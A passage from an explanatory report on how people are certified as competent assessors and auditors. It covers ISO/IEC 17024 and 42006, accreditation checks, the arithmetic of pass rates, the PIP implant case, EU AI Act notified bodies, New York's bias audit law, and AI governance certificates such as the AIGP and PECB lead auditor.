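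The certifier needs procedures for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, or reducing its scope. If a suspended holder doesn't resolve the problem in the time allowed, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. Holders agree to report anything that could affect their ability to meet the requirements, and anyone may complain about a holder. For example, a platform operator could complain about an assessor who missed a fault, but only after discovering the fault.

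Candidates and certificate holders may appeal against the certifier's decisions. Someone who took no part in the disputed decision must decide the appeal or review the outcome. This protects a good assessor from being failed unfairly, but relying parties cannot appeal against a pass and must use the complaints procedure instead.

### How an accreditor checks the certifier

An accreditation body assesses whether the certifier follows all these rules competently and impartially. *Update Notification #97* (2026), from the American accreditor PJLA, lists what its assessors may do when a certifier moves to the new edition. They read the certifier's documents, interview its staff, watch certification activities and review the examinations. They may also evaluate statistical evidence on how the examinations perform (psychometrics) and sample the records behind individual certificates. The amount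 of work depends on factors such as the number and complexity of the schemes, the number of people certified, and how the certifier did in earlier assessments.

The accreditor's checks can uncover a certificate that the certifier issued without the required evidence, or an examination whose versions differ in difficulty. They don't include re-examining certificate holders or observing them at work, so an accreditor could find every record in order and still not know whether the holders were finding faults.

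Accreditors also sell training to the certifiers they assess. The ANSI National Accreditation Board charges $1,075 for its *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Workshop* and recommends it to the certifiers it accredits as a first step in moving to the new edition. Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certifier selling training to its own candidates would count as a threat to impartiality, though a general course on a published standard carries less risk than coaching for a particular assessment.

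Accreditors do sometimes act on what they find. UKAS suspended the accreditation of TWI Certification, whose CSWIP certificates many welding inspectors hold. TWI Certification's *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026), dated 10 July, attributed the suspension to "verification matters" and put certification decisions on hold. TWI Certification (2026) reports that UKAS restored the accreditation on 21 August, after the company completed the required actions.

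Existing CSWIP certificates stayed valid throughout. That was reasonable for the many holders who had done nothing wrong, but TWI did not explain the verification matters in either notice, so an employer could not tell whether the problem had affected a certificate from that June.

### What the third edition changed

The 2026 edition keeps the basic sequence of job analysis, examination and decision. ISO/IEC list three main changes: new and revised definitions, wording aligned with other conformity assessment standards, and requirements for using AI in certification.

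Anastasopoulos (2026), in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, gives examples of what certifiers might use AI for, such as scoring answers, writing items, recognising candidates' faces and detecting patterns that suggest cheating. ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024* adds scheme development and the handling of complaints and appeals. In the February 2025 draft, a certifier that uses AI in any part of the process must:

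- verify, manage and monitor the AI so that it produces the intended results
- validate its outcomes with subject-matter experts
- ensure that staff are competent to use and oversee it
- provide human oversight
- demonstrate that its use is valid, reliable and fair
- tell people when they are communicating with AI and obtain their acknowledgement

The certifier must also publish the context and extent of its AI use. The published edition requires the certifier to document how it deals with risks to impartiality, such as bias. ISO (2026) confirms that the final text still covers validation, human oversight and staff competence. Anastasopoulos, who works for PJLA, reads the final draft as ruling out certification decisions by AI alone.

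People at ANAB's session on these rules asked whether they could use commercial AI tools, since certifiers have no part in training them. The draft requires certifiers to validate the outcomes but not to inspect the model, so commercial tools are probably acceptable. A certifier could have human examiners mark a sample of the same answers and compare the scores. This would show whether the AI agrees with the examiners, though the examiners might be wrong too.

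Certifiers have 36 months to change over to the new edition. IAS (2026), the policy of another American accreditor, gives the period as 27 March 2026 to 27 March 2029, while PJLA gives the end date as 31 March. IAS will suspend the accreditation of a certifier that misses the deadline and cancel it if the certifier has not corrected the problem within six months. PJLA allows certifiers to move existing certificate holders to the new edition at their normal recertification.

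An accredited certificate issued in late 2026 may therefore come from a certifier that its accreditor has not yet checked against the AI rules. In August 2026, UKAS was still using the 2012 edition when it accredited PECB's scheme for auditors of AI management systems, according to PECB (2026).

### What a pass tells a relying party

Even a well-run examination passes some people who cannot do the job and fails some who can. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the shutdown scheme and 40% of them are competent. The examination passes 90% of the competent applicants and 30% of the others:

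| | Applicants | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Not competent | 600 | 180 | 420 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 460 |

Of the 540 people who receive a certificate, 360 (67%) are competent, compared with 40% of all applicants. The certificate is therefore useful evidence of competence, but one in three holders still cannot do the job.

The general formula, with *b* as the share of applicants who are competent, *p* as the pass rate among them and *q* as the pass rate among the others, is:

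> share of holders who are competent = *bp* ÷ (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

If *p* and *q* are equal, they cancel out and the answer is *b*. The relying party therefore learns nothing about a person's competence from a certificate if competent and incompetent people pass the examination equally often, however hard it is.

The overall pass rate cannot reveal this problem. It is 54% in the example, but it would also be 54% if both groups passed at that rate. The draft does not require certifiers to publish even the overall rate.

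The result also depends on the share of applicants who are competent. If 80% of applicants are competent, 92% of those who pass the same examination are competent. If only 10% of applicants are competent, as may happen in a new field that attracts a rush of applicants, only 25% of those who pass are. A certifier could therefore copy a respected examination into such a field without making any mistakes and still give three-quarters of its certificates to people who could not do the job.

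Resits make a certificate even weaker evidence of competence. Suppose that applicants who fail may try again, up to a total of three attempts, and that luck on one attempt does not affect the next. Nearly all the competent applicants eventually pass, but so do 66% of the others, and only half the certificate holders are competent. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn between them and some know too little ever to pass. Resits still weaken the evidence, though, which matters when a certificate does not show how many attempts the holder needed.

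A higher pass mark can increase the share of certificate holders who are competent, but it also excludes more competent applicants. If it cut the pass rates to 70% of competent applicants and 10% of the others, 82% of holders would be competent, but the examination would turn away 120 competent people instead of 40. A higher mark may be justified for a job in which a missed fault could kill people, provided that enough assessors remain to do the work.

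### Does the examination cover the job, and do holders do it better?

The rates of 90% and 30% in the example are invented. To measure them, someone would have to determine who is competent by a means other than the examination, perhaps by giving certificate holders and failed candidates the same real assessment and counting the faults each group found. Such a result would be evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a test result or credential predicts later job performance.

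Content validity is the extent to which an examination covers the job. Evidence for it comes from the job analysis and from experts who check that each part of the examination corresponds to a task or competence on the list. An examination for shutdown assessors that left out hidden faults would have poor content validity, and the certifier could discover this without observing anyone on the job.

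ISO/IEC 17024 requires evidence of content validity. In the draft, the certifier must show that the job analysis supports the examination content and that the assessment methods match the competence requirements. It must also periodically collect evidence that each examination remains fair, valid and reliable. But ISO/IEC define validity as evidence that an assessment measures what it is intended to measure "as defined by the certification scheme". The draft does not require a certifier to show that certificate holders do the job better than people without the certificate. The closest requirement is that pass and fail decisions be valid, which a certifier could probably show with an Angoff panel and item statistics.

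This choice has practical reasons. A certifier usually loses track of the people it fails, so it can't compare them with certificate holders. Serious accidents are rare, and an assessor who misses a fault may never hear of it. A small certifier could not reasonably run a long study before issuing its first certificate.

For some jobs, an examination that covers the tasks well is also a fair substitute for observing someone at work. A welder who makes a sound weld in front of an examiner has done the actual job, and there is little reason to expect a much worse weld the following week. Safety assessment is harder to test this way. QinetiQ's staff did not open the reports on the Nimrod's hazards, but they would almost certainly have opened them in an examination that told them to look for unresolved hazards. An examination can cover every task in the job analysis without reproducing the conditions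 in which people neglect those tasks, such as trust in the manufacturer and pressure from a customer who wants the work finished.

Surveillance could provide some of the missing evidence. If the shutdown scheme reviewed a sample of each holder's real assessments, the certifier could compare the faults holders missed with their examination scores. That would show whether high scorers did better than those who barely passed, although it would not cover candidates who failed. Research is needed to establish whether credentials in other professions have passed such tests, since a scheme's accreditation does not show this.

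### Functional safety certificates from the TÜV companies

In functional safety, some of the best-known credentials come from TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, two German testing and certification companies. Employers often treat these credentials as proof of competence, but some depend on completing a course in a way that accredited certification normally does not.

To earn TÜV Rheinland's *FS Engineer* certificate, a person must complete a course, pass its final examination, and have an engineering degree and at least three years' experience in functional safety. For two of the courses, a letter from the employer confirming equivalent responsibilities can replace the degree. People without enough experience may take the examination first and receive the certificate once they have gained it. The certificate names a topic, such as shutdown systems or machinery. TÜV Rheinland publishes a list of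 holders, so anyone relying on a certificate can easily check it.

The certificate confirms that the holder attended the course, passed the examination and gained knowledge to use in daily work. It certifies knowledge, whereas certification under ISO/IEC 17024 is meant to show that someone can do a job. The three years of experience may come from any application of functional safety. If John Smith's work in the car plant counts, he could meet the experience requirement for a certificate in shutdown systems without having worked on a shutdown system.

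Nobody can earn TÜV Rheinland's certificate by taking the examination alone. A certifier under ISO/IEC 17024 may require training, but it cannot insist on its own course if a course elsewhere has an equivalent outcome. TÜV Rheinland's description of the certificate does not mention accreditation, so a buyer who needs accreditation would have to ask about it.

The examination also comes straight after the course, which is the timing HSE warns employers about. Rockwell Automation, which provides a course for one of TÜV Rheinland's machinery certificates, sets the pass grade at 70%. The Angoff example also gave 70%, but a fixed grade is not necessarily the score a barely competent candidate would get. If the questions were easy, that candidate might score 90%, and many less competent people would pass.

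Renewal is lenient. The certificate lasts five years, and the holder can extend it for another five with a list of projects and a letter from an employer or customer. The next extension requires another examination and lasts ten years. An engineer who passes at 30 needs no other examination until 40, and passing that one extends the certificate until 50. The letter has some value, since ISO tells certifiers to consider evidence of continuing work at recertification. But an employer who writes it has an interest in keeping its engineers certified, and a letter confirming that an engineer completed ten projects may not show whether the work was done well.

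The TÜV name alone does not show which kind of credential someone holds. TÜV NORD offers a three-stage programme for functional safety engineers, coordinators and managers. It calls itself an accredited service provider, but that accreditation may not cover the programme. TÜV NORD CERT has a scheme for experts in ISO 21448, the standard on automated vehicles that misinterpret their surroundings. The scheme requires work experience, at least 60 teaching units of 45 minutes and a final examination.

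ANAB (2025) accredits organisations that issue training certificates, using a separate American standard, ANSI/ASTM E2659. An "accredited certificate" may therefore come from a certifier that meets ISO/IEC 17024 or from a course provider that meets E2659, so a relying party needs to ask which standard applies.

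## What must auditors and audit firms prove before they may certify or inspect?

Course certificates are issued to individuals, but clients usually buy audits from firms, which decide whom to send. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to firms that certify management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to pursue an aim such as quality or information security. The standard requires these firms to prove that their people are competent, and an accreditor checks the proof.

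### The firm's duty

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), reproduces the standard's clauses so that firms can show how they meet each one. A firm must first write down the knowledge and skills needed for each function, from choosing the audit team to deciding whether to certify. It must do this separately for each management system standard and technical area. An auditor the firm considers competent to audit a hospital's quality system is therefore not automatically competent to audit a bank's information security.

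The firm must then assess each person before giving them responsibility. For a new auditor, a competent evaluator must watch them conduct an audit as part of this assessment. After that, the firm monitors everyone involved, more closely where the work is frequent or risky. Its monitoring of auditors must combine on-site observation, reviews of their reports, and feedback from clients or the market. The firm must also demonstrate that its evaluation methods are effective.

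An audit firm's evaluation of its own auditors is in one respect better evidence than a personal certificate, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the firm to watch them in the field, while a certifier of persons under ISO/IEC 17024 might never see a certificate holder at work. But the firm is judging its own staff, and it depends on them to earn fees. Client feedback is also a doubtful check, since a client has little reason to complain about an easy audit.

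Whoever decides on certification must not have carried out the audit and must be competent to evaluate its results. A good reviewer can spot a conclusion that lacks evidence, but will have much more trouble spotting a question the auditor never asked, because the reviewer works mostly from what the auditor wrote down.

### File review and witnessed audits

IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) defines the two ways accreditors test all this. In a file review, the accreditor reads the records of a particular certification to see whether the firm followed its own procedures. In a witnessed audit, the accreditor's assessors watch the firm's team audit a real client. The IAF no longer exists, but ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents* still lists the document, now under Global ACI.

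The accreditor chooses which audits to watch. It considers complaints, the number of clients, rapid growth in a region or technical area, and how far it trusts the firm's own evaluation of auditors. Before each audit, its assessors receive the audit plan, the team's competence records and the firm's reasons for the time allowed. They normally watch the whole on-site audit. They may not question the client or offer it an opinion. They give the audit team feedback only afterwards, when the client has left the room.

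The assessors' report covers the audit team's planning, competence and technique, including how the team sampled records and followed up what it found. It also lists significant findings that the team missed, which comes close to testing judgment directly. For example, auditors at a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might read an impact assessment that never considers disabled applicants. If they record no problem, an assessor who reads the same document can report that they missed one.

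The assessor is less likely to notice a document that the auditors never open. IAF rules entitle assessors to see whatever the audit team reviews, but the ban on questioning the client makes it hard for them to look for anything else. QinetiQ's mistake on the Nimrod was to leave documents unread in this way.

The firm also knows which audit the accreditor will attend. It is not expected to change the team, plan or duration, and must justify any change, but auditors will probably be more thorough when they know someone is watching. Witnessing is therefore better evidence of what a team can do than of what it normally does. Clients cannot easily avoid being witnessed. A client that refuses without an acceptable reason can lose its accredited certificate, and it may not escape by moving to another certifier.

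### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1 for firms that certify such systems.

Its generic competence requirements oblige the firm to define what each function needs to know, including knowledge of the client's technical area. The technical area may be a field of AI, such as computer vision, or an application, such as fraud detection, or both. For the company in the example it might be language processing for recruitment. The specific requirements then list subjects, and divide them between what every auditor must know and what the team may pool. NABCB's form gives the full text, of which these are the main points:

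| Subject | Every auditor | The team between them |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Basic concepts, terminology and the life cycle of an AI system | Algorithms, data science and machine learning |
| AI management | ISO/IEC 42001, its documents, and roles in AI governance | All the controls listed in ISO/IEC 42001 and how organisations implement them |
| Risk | Typical risks in the client's sector | Risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias |
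| Client's sector | Terminology, processes and usual practices | Codes of conduct for trustworthy AI, and software development |
| Law | No separate minimum | Legal obligations that apply to AI |
| Auditing | Principles of auditing | Tracing signs of serious harm to people back to a weakness in the management system |

Each auditor needs to know what machine learning is, but only the team as a whole needs to know how it works. People who review audit reports need the same knowledge as the team. The person who signs the decision can know less if someone else has reviewed the report.

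Audit firms have good reasons to pool expertise across a team. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in AI assurance, which checks whether AI systems and the organisations behind them deserve trust. Interviewees considered technical, legal and risk management knowledge essential, but generally thought nobody was likely to have all three in depth. They preferred a team of specialists to several generalists. ICAEW, an English accountancy body, likewise describes the skills as "not naturally present in one person" in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025).

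Specialists also have to understand one another, which Groves and colleagues treat as a separate competence. A lawyer may know that a rule forbids indirect discrimination but not which test would reveal it, while the data scientist who could run the test may not know the rule exists. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the team as a whole to have the necessary knowledge, but a witnessed audit is more likely to show whether that knowledge reaches the person who needs it.

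### Four years, 24 hours and ten days

Auditors must also show where their knowledge came from. Evidence can include recognised qualifications, such as the lead-auditor certificates that training companies sell to individuals, as well as registration, training, professional development records and AI management audits that a competent auditor has witnessed. In addition, the firm must make sure that every auditor has:

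- education or training equivalent to a university degree
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training on auditing AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three audits, within the last five years and under supervision
- up-to-date knowledge of AI and auditing

The ten days of audit experience can come from auditing any management system, so none need involve AI. The year of AI work can also be of any kind. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees called the methods for evaluating AI agents and those for existing generative models "80% non-overlapping", so a year spent on one type of system may be poor preparation for another.

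Suppose the certifier wants to send a data scientist with ten years' experience of language models to audit the recruitment software company. If the data scientist has never taken part in an audit, they can go only as a technical expert, which means they may advise the team but not act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany them. However, an information security specialist with one year of AI work and ten days of auditing could write the findings. These rules make sense if the main task is to test a management system against a standard, but much less sense if anyone expects the audit to judge the model itself.

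Team leaders must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, under an experienced auditor who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Hardly anyone could meet this condition when the standard appeared. Until the end of 2027, audits of information security management systems may count in place of the ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The experience behind an audit in late 2026 may therefore come largely from information security, which is hard to avoid in a new profession.

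Information security, the field that supplies many of the auditors, has moved away from fixed numbers like these. According to UKAS's *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, the field's equivalent standard dropped its quantitative rules on experience and training in 2024, including the four years of work. By March 2025 somebody had asked European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, whether six months or a year would now be enough. Although a minimum number of years is a crude measure of competence, an accreditor can check it, and a firm that is short of auditors cannot negotiate a lower one.

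### Which accreditors apply it?

ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 and one of ANAB's own accreditation rules among the requirements for American certifiers. NABCB has added ISO/IEC 42006 to the Indian review form. BSI, the British standards body, states that certifiers must now comply with the standard to offer accredited certification, though BSI also sells it. In Europe, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for public comment as a draft European standard between August and October 2026.

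UKAS started with a pilot. In September 2025 it was witnessing audits in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more had applied. UKAS also had to acquire expertise, so it formed a technical advisory committee, hired specialists under contract and appealed for more. UKAS gave BSI the first accreditation in January 2026, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). By 10 March, BSI also held accreditation from ANAB and the Dutch accreditor, RvA (BSI, 2026).

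### A competent audit of the wrong thing

An auditor who meets every requirement in ISO/IEC 42006 may still be unable to judge an AI model, because the job is to audit a management system. The auditor determines whether that system is effective, whether the client has used its risk assessment to identify the controls it needs, and whether the client has met its own objectives. The client can withhold confidential source code and raw data from the audit team. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without them, and may proceed if it can.

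Certifiers must make part of this limit explicit by stating on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A client that wants a mark on an AI product needs a product certification scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and that scheme can use the management system certificate, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, warns that people sometimes assume ISO/IEC 42006 covers any AI audit, when it applies to "a very specific audit".

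An AI auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little work or an enormous amount, and added, "if I could build a Walmart between the two, then it's not really useful". Other interviewees objected that such standards check whether a process exists, not how well a company carries it out. A two-page impact assessment and a six-month study of rejected applicants could both satisfy the same criterion.

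The auditor's criticism was that the certificate fails to distinguish good management from bad. Pointing out that process audits were never meant to test models doesn't answer this, though it is a fair reply to people who expected a management certificate to show that a product was sound. An organisation that assigns responsibility, keeps records and follows up on failures is more likely to notice when its software goes wrong, and somebody else can test the software.

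ISO/IEC 42006 may help a little with that. The auditor must judge effectiveness, and a team that understands bias and impact assessment is more likely to reject the two-page version. But one interviewee, who works on certification in AI assurance, noted that when a standard is generic, the assurance provider must decide what is acceptable. Two competent teams could then reach opposite conclusions about the same company, whose customers would see only the certificate.

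### The PIP breast implants

A management system audit can miss serious fraud, as the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed. For years PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

European law required PIP to have its quality system assessed by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess compliance with product law. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. The Court of Justice of the European Union recorded in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that the firm visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth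 from the auditors.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all the necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The German courts rejected her claim, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

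TÜV Rheinland's auditors never tested any silicone, so more expertise in it would have made little difference. A more suspicious auditor might have compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold, but the ordinary scope of the audit did not require this. Anyone relying on the certificate would have needed to know that the audit covered PIP's procedures but not the contents of the implants.

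### Europe's stricter rules for medical devices

The EU has since widened the audits and raised the qualifications required of auditors. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years, and test samples of the devices or samples from the production line.

Annex VII of that regulation also sets unusually exact requirements for staff. People who review a product's technical documents need a relevant degree and four years' professional experience with health care products, including two years designing, making, testing or using the device or technology in question, or working in the science they are to assess. Site auditors also need four years' experience with health care products, but two of those years must be in quality management, and they need training in audit techniques that enables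 them to challenge a quality system. Only the notified body's own employees may make the final decision on a certificate. If the body wants to authorise someone who does not fully meet the criteria, it must justify this to the authority that supervises it.

This separates product review from site auditing, a distinction ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't need because it covers only the management system. A product reviewer must have worked with the technology and a site auditor must know how organisations go wrong, so neither can replace the other.

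### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also uses notified bodies, but its requirements for their staff are much more general. Article 31 does not specify a degree, number of years of experience or examination. It requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They must work with "the requisite competence in the specific field", even when they subcontract the work, and have enough internal expertise to evaluate subcontractors' work. They must also have permanently available technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI systems, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

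A notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. If the provider's tests are not satisfactory, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters. Some of its staff therefore need to be able to test a model, which ISO/IEC 42006 does not require anyone to do. The authority that designates the body has to decide what counts as enough experience for this, and authorities in different countries could easily decide differently.

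Few AI systems need assessment by a notified body. The Act lists eight areas in which AI may count as high-risk, including education, employment and law enforcement. Providers assess their own systems in seven of these areas. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a provider may choose self-assessment if it fully applies harmonised European standards. If no such standards exist, or the provider applies them only in part, it must use a notified body. For biometric systems meant for police or immigration authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

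AI can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one. It then goes through that product's usual assessment, which involves a notified body if the product's rules require an outside assessor. The Act as adopted in 2024 included medical devices in this group, so reviewers of software that reads scans could have to meet the qualifications in the device regulation. General-purpose models come under separate rules that don't involve notified bodies.

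The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but most of their potential clients have later deadlines. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives notified bodies more time to find qualified people but also leaves them with little practice before the duties begin.

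### New York's independent auditors

The recruitment software company in the earlier example could assess itself under the AI Act. In New York City, by contrast, Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

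The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the scope of the audit. The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The rules require no qualification, experience, examination or accreditation, so someone who has never analysed a dataset is eligible if they have no conflict of interest.

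Perhaps the city thought the task was too simple to need more. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 18%:

> 18% ÷ 30% = 0.6

This calculation is easy, but it takes more skill to judge whether the data represent the people who will apply, or whether a difference in a small group is due to chance. The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. Several of Groves and colleagues' interviewees considered the measure an inadequate guide to the risks, and one pointed out that it ignores accuracy. For example, a tool that rejected applicants at random would score close to 1.

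Reviews of the law have been mostly critical. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define an independent auditor. Auditors also had trouble getting data from vendors and employers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

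The state comptroller's office audited enforcement and published its findings in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know enough about the software that rejected them to make one. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such software did not reach the right place.

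## What do the AI governance and AI audit certificates test?

New York City accepts any impartial person as an AI auditor. An employer who wants more evidence of competence can look for one of the certificates in AI governance or AI audit, most of which are less than three years old. Some are for people who manage their own company's use of AI and others are for people who audit somebody else's, but the titles are so similar that a buyer could easily confuse them.

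### The main certificates

The IAPP, an association that began by serving privacy professionals, has issued the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate since 2024. All the association's examinations consist of multiple-choice questions, some about a short scenario, according to its handbook for candidates (IAPP, 2025). Anyone may sit the AIGP examination. *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained*, a guide from Training Camp, which sells preparation courses, lists no prerequisites.

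PECB, a certifier, issues two certificates for auditors of AI management systems based on the same exam. For the *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* certificate, PECB also requires five years' work experience, including two with AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing such systems. It lists no experience requirement for the *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor* certificate.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, launched two AI certificates in 2025 for people who already hold an established credential. Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for auditors and accountants, and Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for security managers. The table gives ISACA's terms at launch.

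| Certificate | Prerequisites | Examination | Topics | Renewal | Accredited for this certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP: AIGP | None | 100 multiple-choice questions | Foundations, law and standards, governing development, governing use | 20 credits of continuing education every two years, plus a fee or membership | No |
| PECB: Lead Auditor | Five years' work, two of them with AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing | PECB's lead auditor examination | Seven domains, five of them about auditing | Reports of professional development and a fee | Yes, by UKAS since August 2026 |
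| PECB: Provisional Auditor | None listed | The same examination | The same | Not listed with the entry criteria | Not on UKAS's schedule |
| ISACA: AAIA | An audit or accountancy credential | 90 multiple-choice questions | Governance and risk 33%, operations 46%, audit techniques 21% | Ten hours of continuing education a year | Not at launch |
| ISACA: AAISM | A security credential | 90 multiple-choice questions | Governance 31%, risk 31%, technologies and controls 38% | Ten hours of continuing education a year | Not at launch |

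None of the five certificates requires a candidate to test an AI model. The only practical requirement is the lead auditor's 300 hours, or about 37 eight-hour days. By comparison, ISO/IEC 42006 requires only ten days from a certification firm's auditors, and these can be on any kind of management system.

PECB's requirement of two years' experience is a lot to ask in such a young field. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so someone who qualified as a lead auditor in August 2026 must have started working with it within about eight months, unless PECB counts AI management work done before the standard was published.

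The provisional certificate avoids this problem because it requires no experience. PECB still describes it as proof that the holder "has gained the necessary expertise to audit" AI management systems. A client can conclude that the holder passed an exam on auditing, but the holder may never have attended an audit.

Other organisations treat AI auditing as a separate trade. IEEE, the engineers' association, runs CertifAIEd, which certifies both products and people against criteria for accountability, transparency, privacy and bias. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, examines auditors on particular sets of those criteria. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is mainly a membership body. BABL AI, which carries out bias audits for clients, also trains auditors. Its programme is the closest of these to the skills that New York's bias audits require, because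 it includes the statistics of testing for bias and accuracy and covers questions such as whether a difference in a small group is due to chance.

### What the AIGP examination covers

IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* describes how the association condensed the AIGP syllabus from seven domains to four, and gives the exam's time limit as three hours, including an optional break. In the 2025 version, roughly a quarter of the scored questions covered law and standards, about a fifth covered the foundations of AI governance, and the rest covered governing the development and use of AI. Statistics and testing have no domain of their own and come up mainly as activities that an organisation should arrange. A candidate may therefore need to know that a team should check a model for bias before releasing it, but never has to run the check.

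The handbook claims more for the certificate, saying it shows that a person "can ensure safety and trust in the development and deployment" of ethical AI, but no multiple-choice exam can show this. IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of preparation in its study guide, though it adds that candidates may need more or less depending on their experience. Thirty hours is enough to learn the outline of the EU AI Act and the vocabulary of risk management. That may be nearly all a company lawyer needs to take part usefully in decisions about AI, but it is little preparation for judging whether a system is safe.

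The exam seems to be carefully made. The exam development board surveys working professionals to draw up the syllabus. The pass mark comes from trial runs, statistical analysis and the board's review, and the association then converts it to 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. In the handbook's hypothetical example, a candidate needs 50 correct answers out of 75 to score 300. On a version with harder questions, 48 might be enough.

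The handbook describes the members of the exam development boards as privacy professionals with relevant experience. That wording covers all the association's exams and may predate the AI certificate, so the AIGP board could well include AI specialists. The board's membership matters to a relying party because the board decides which topics are critical to the field, and privacy specialists might well think of personal data first.

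Each year the association changes about 10% to 15% of an examination's content. Even at 15% a year, replacing half of it would take more than three years, which is a long time in AI but may be adequate for the questions about law. Certificate holders don't have to sit the newer questions. Instead, IAPP's *CPE policy* requires 20 credits of continuing education in each two-year term.

Candidates also sign a confidentiality agreement that bars them, for three years after the examination, from creating or contributing to any certification that competes with the association's own. The association presumably wants to stop people from copying its questions, but the agreement's other clauses already forbid that. AI governance is a small field, and many of the people best placed to design a better examination have probably taken this one.

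The IAPP does not hold accreditation for the AIGP. Its *ANAB Accreditation* lists four accredited certificates, all in privacy. According to the handbook, the AIGP follows the same rigorous policies as these four. That may well be true, since the IAPP runs all five, but no accreditor has confirmed it.

Accreditation would require the association to base the examination on an analysis of the job, and until recently it was unclear what the job was. On 30 September 2026 the association published *AI Governance Skills Framework*, in which Casovan asks, "But who are these professionals?" The framework describes the executives who answer for AI governance and the various specialists who do the work. The association had by then been certifying AI governance professionals for about two years. It had earlier surveyed professionals for its syllabus, so it had some information about the job when it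 wrote the examination.

### A count of the lead auditor syllabus

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* lists what a lead auditor must be able to do, in enough detail to count. The syllabus has seven domains and 47 competencies:

| Subject | Competencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, conducting, reporting and managing audits | 35 | 74% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, related standards and the certification system | 8 | 17% |
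| AI itself | 4 | 9% |

These shares give a fair idea of what PECB thinks the job involves, though the number of exam questions on each subject may differ from them.

Three of the 47 competencies involve law. An auditor must be able to relate ISO/IEC 42001 to regulatory frameworks, identify ethical issues in light of regulatory requirements, and consider the legal implications of irregularities at the company. One competency involves statistics. It requires the auditor to apply audit sampling methods, which means choosing which records to read. This is a different skill from judging whether a model's error rate differs between two groups of people.

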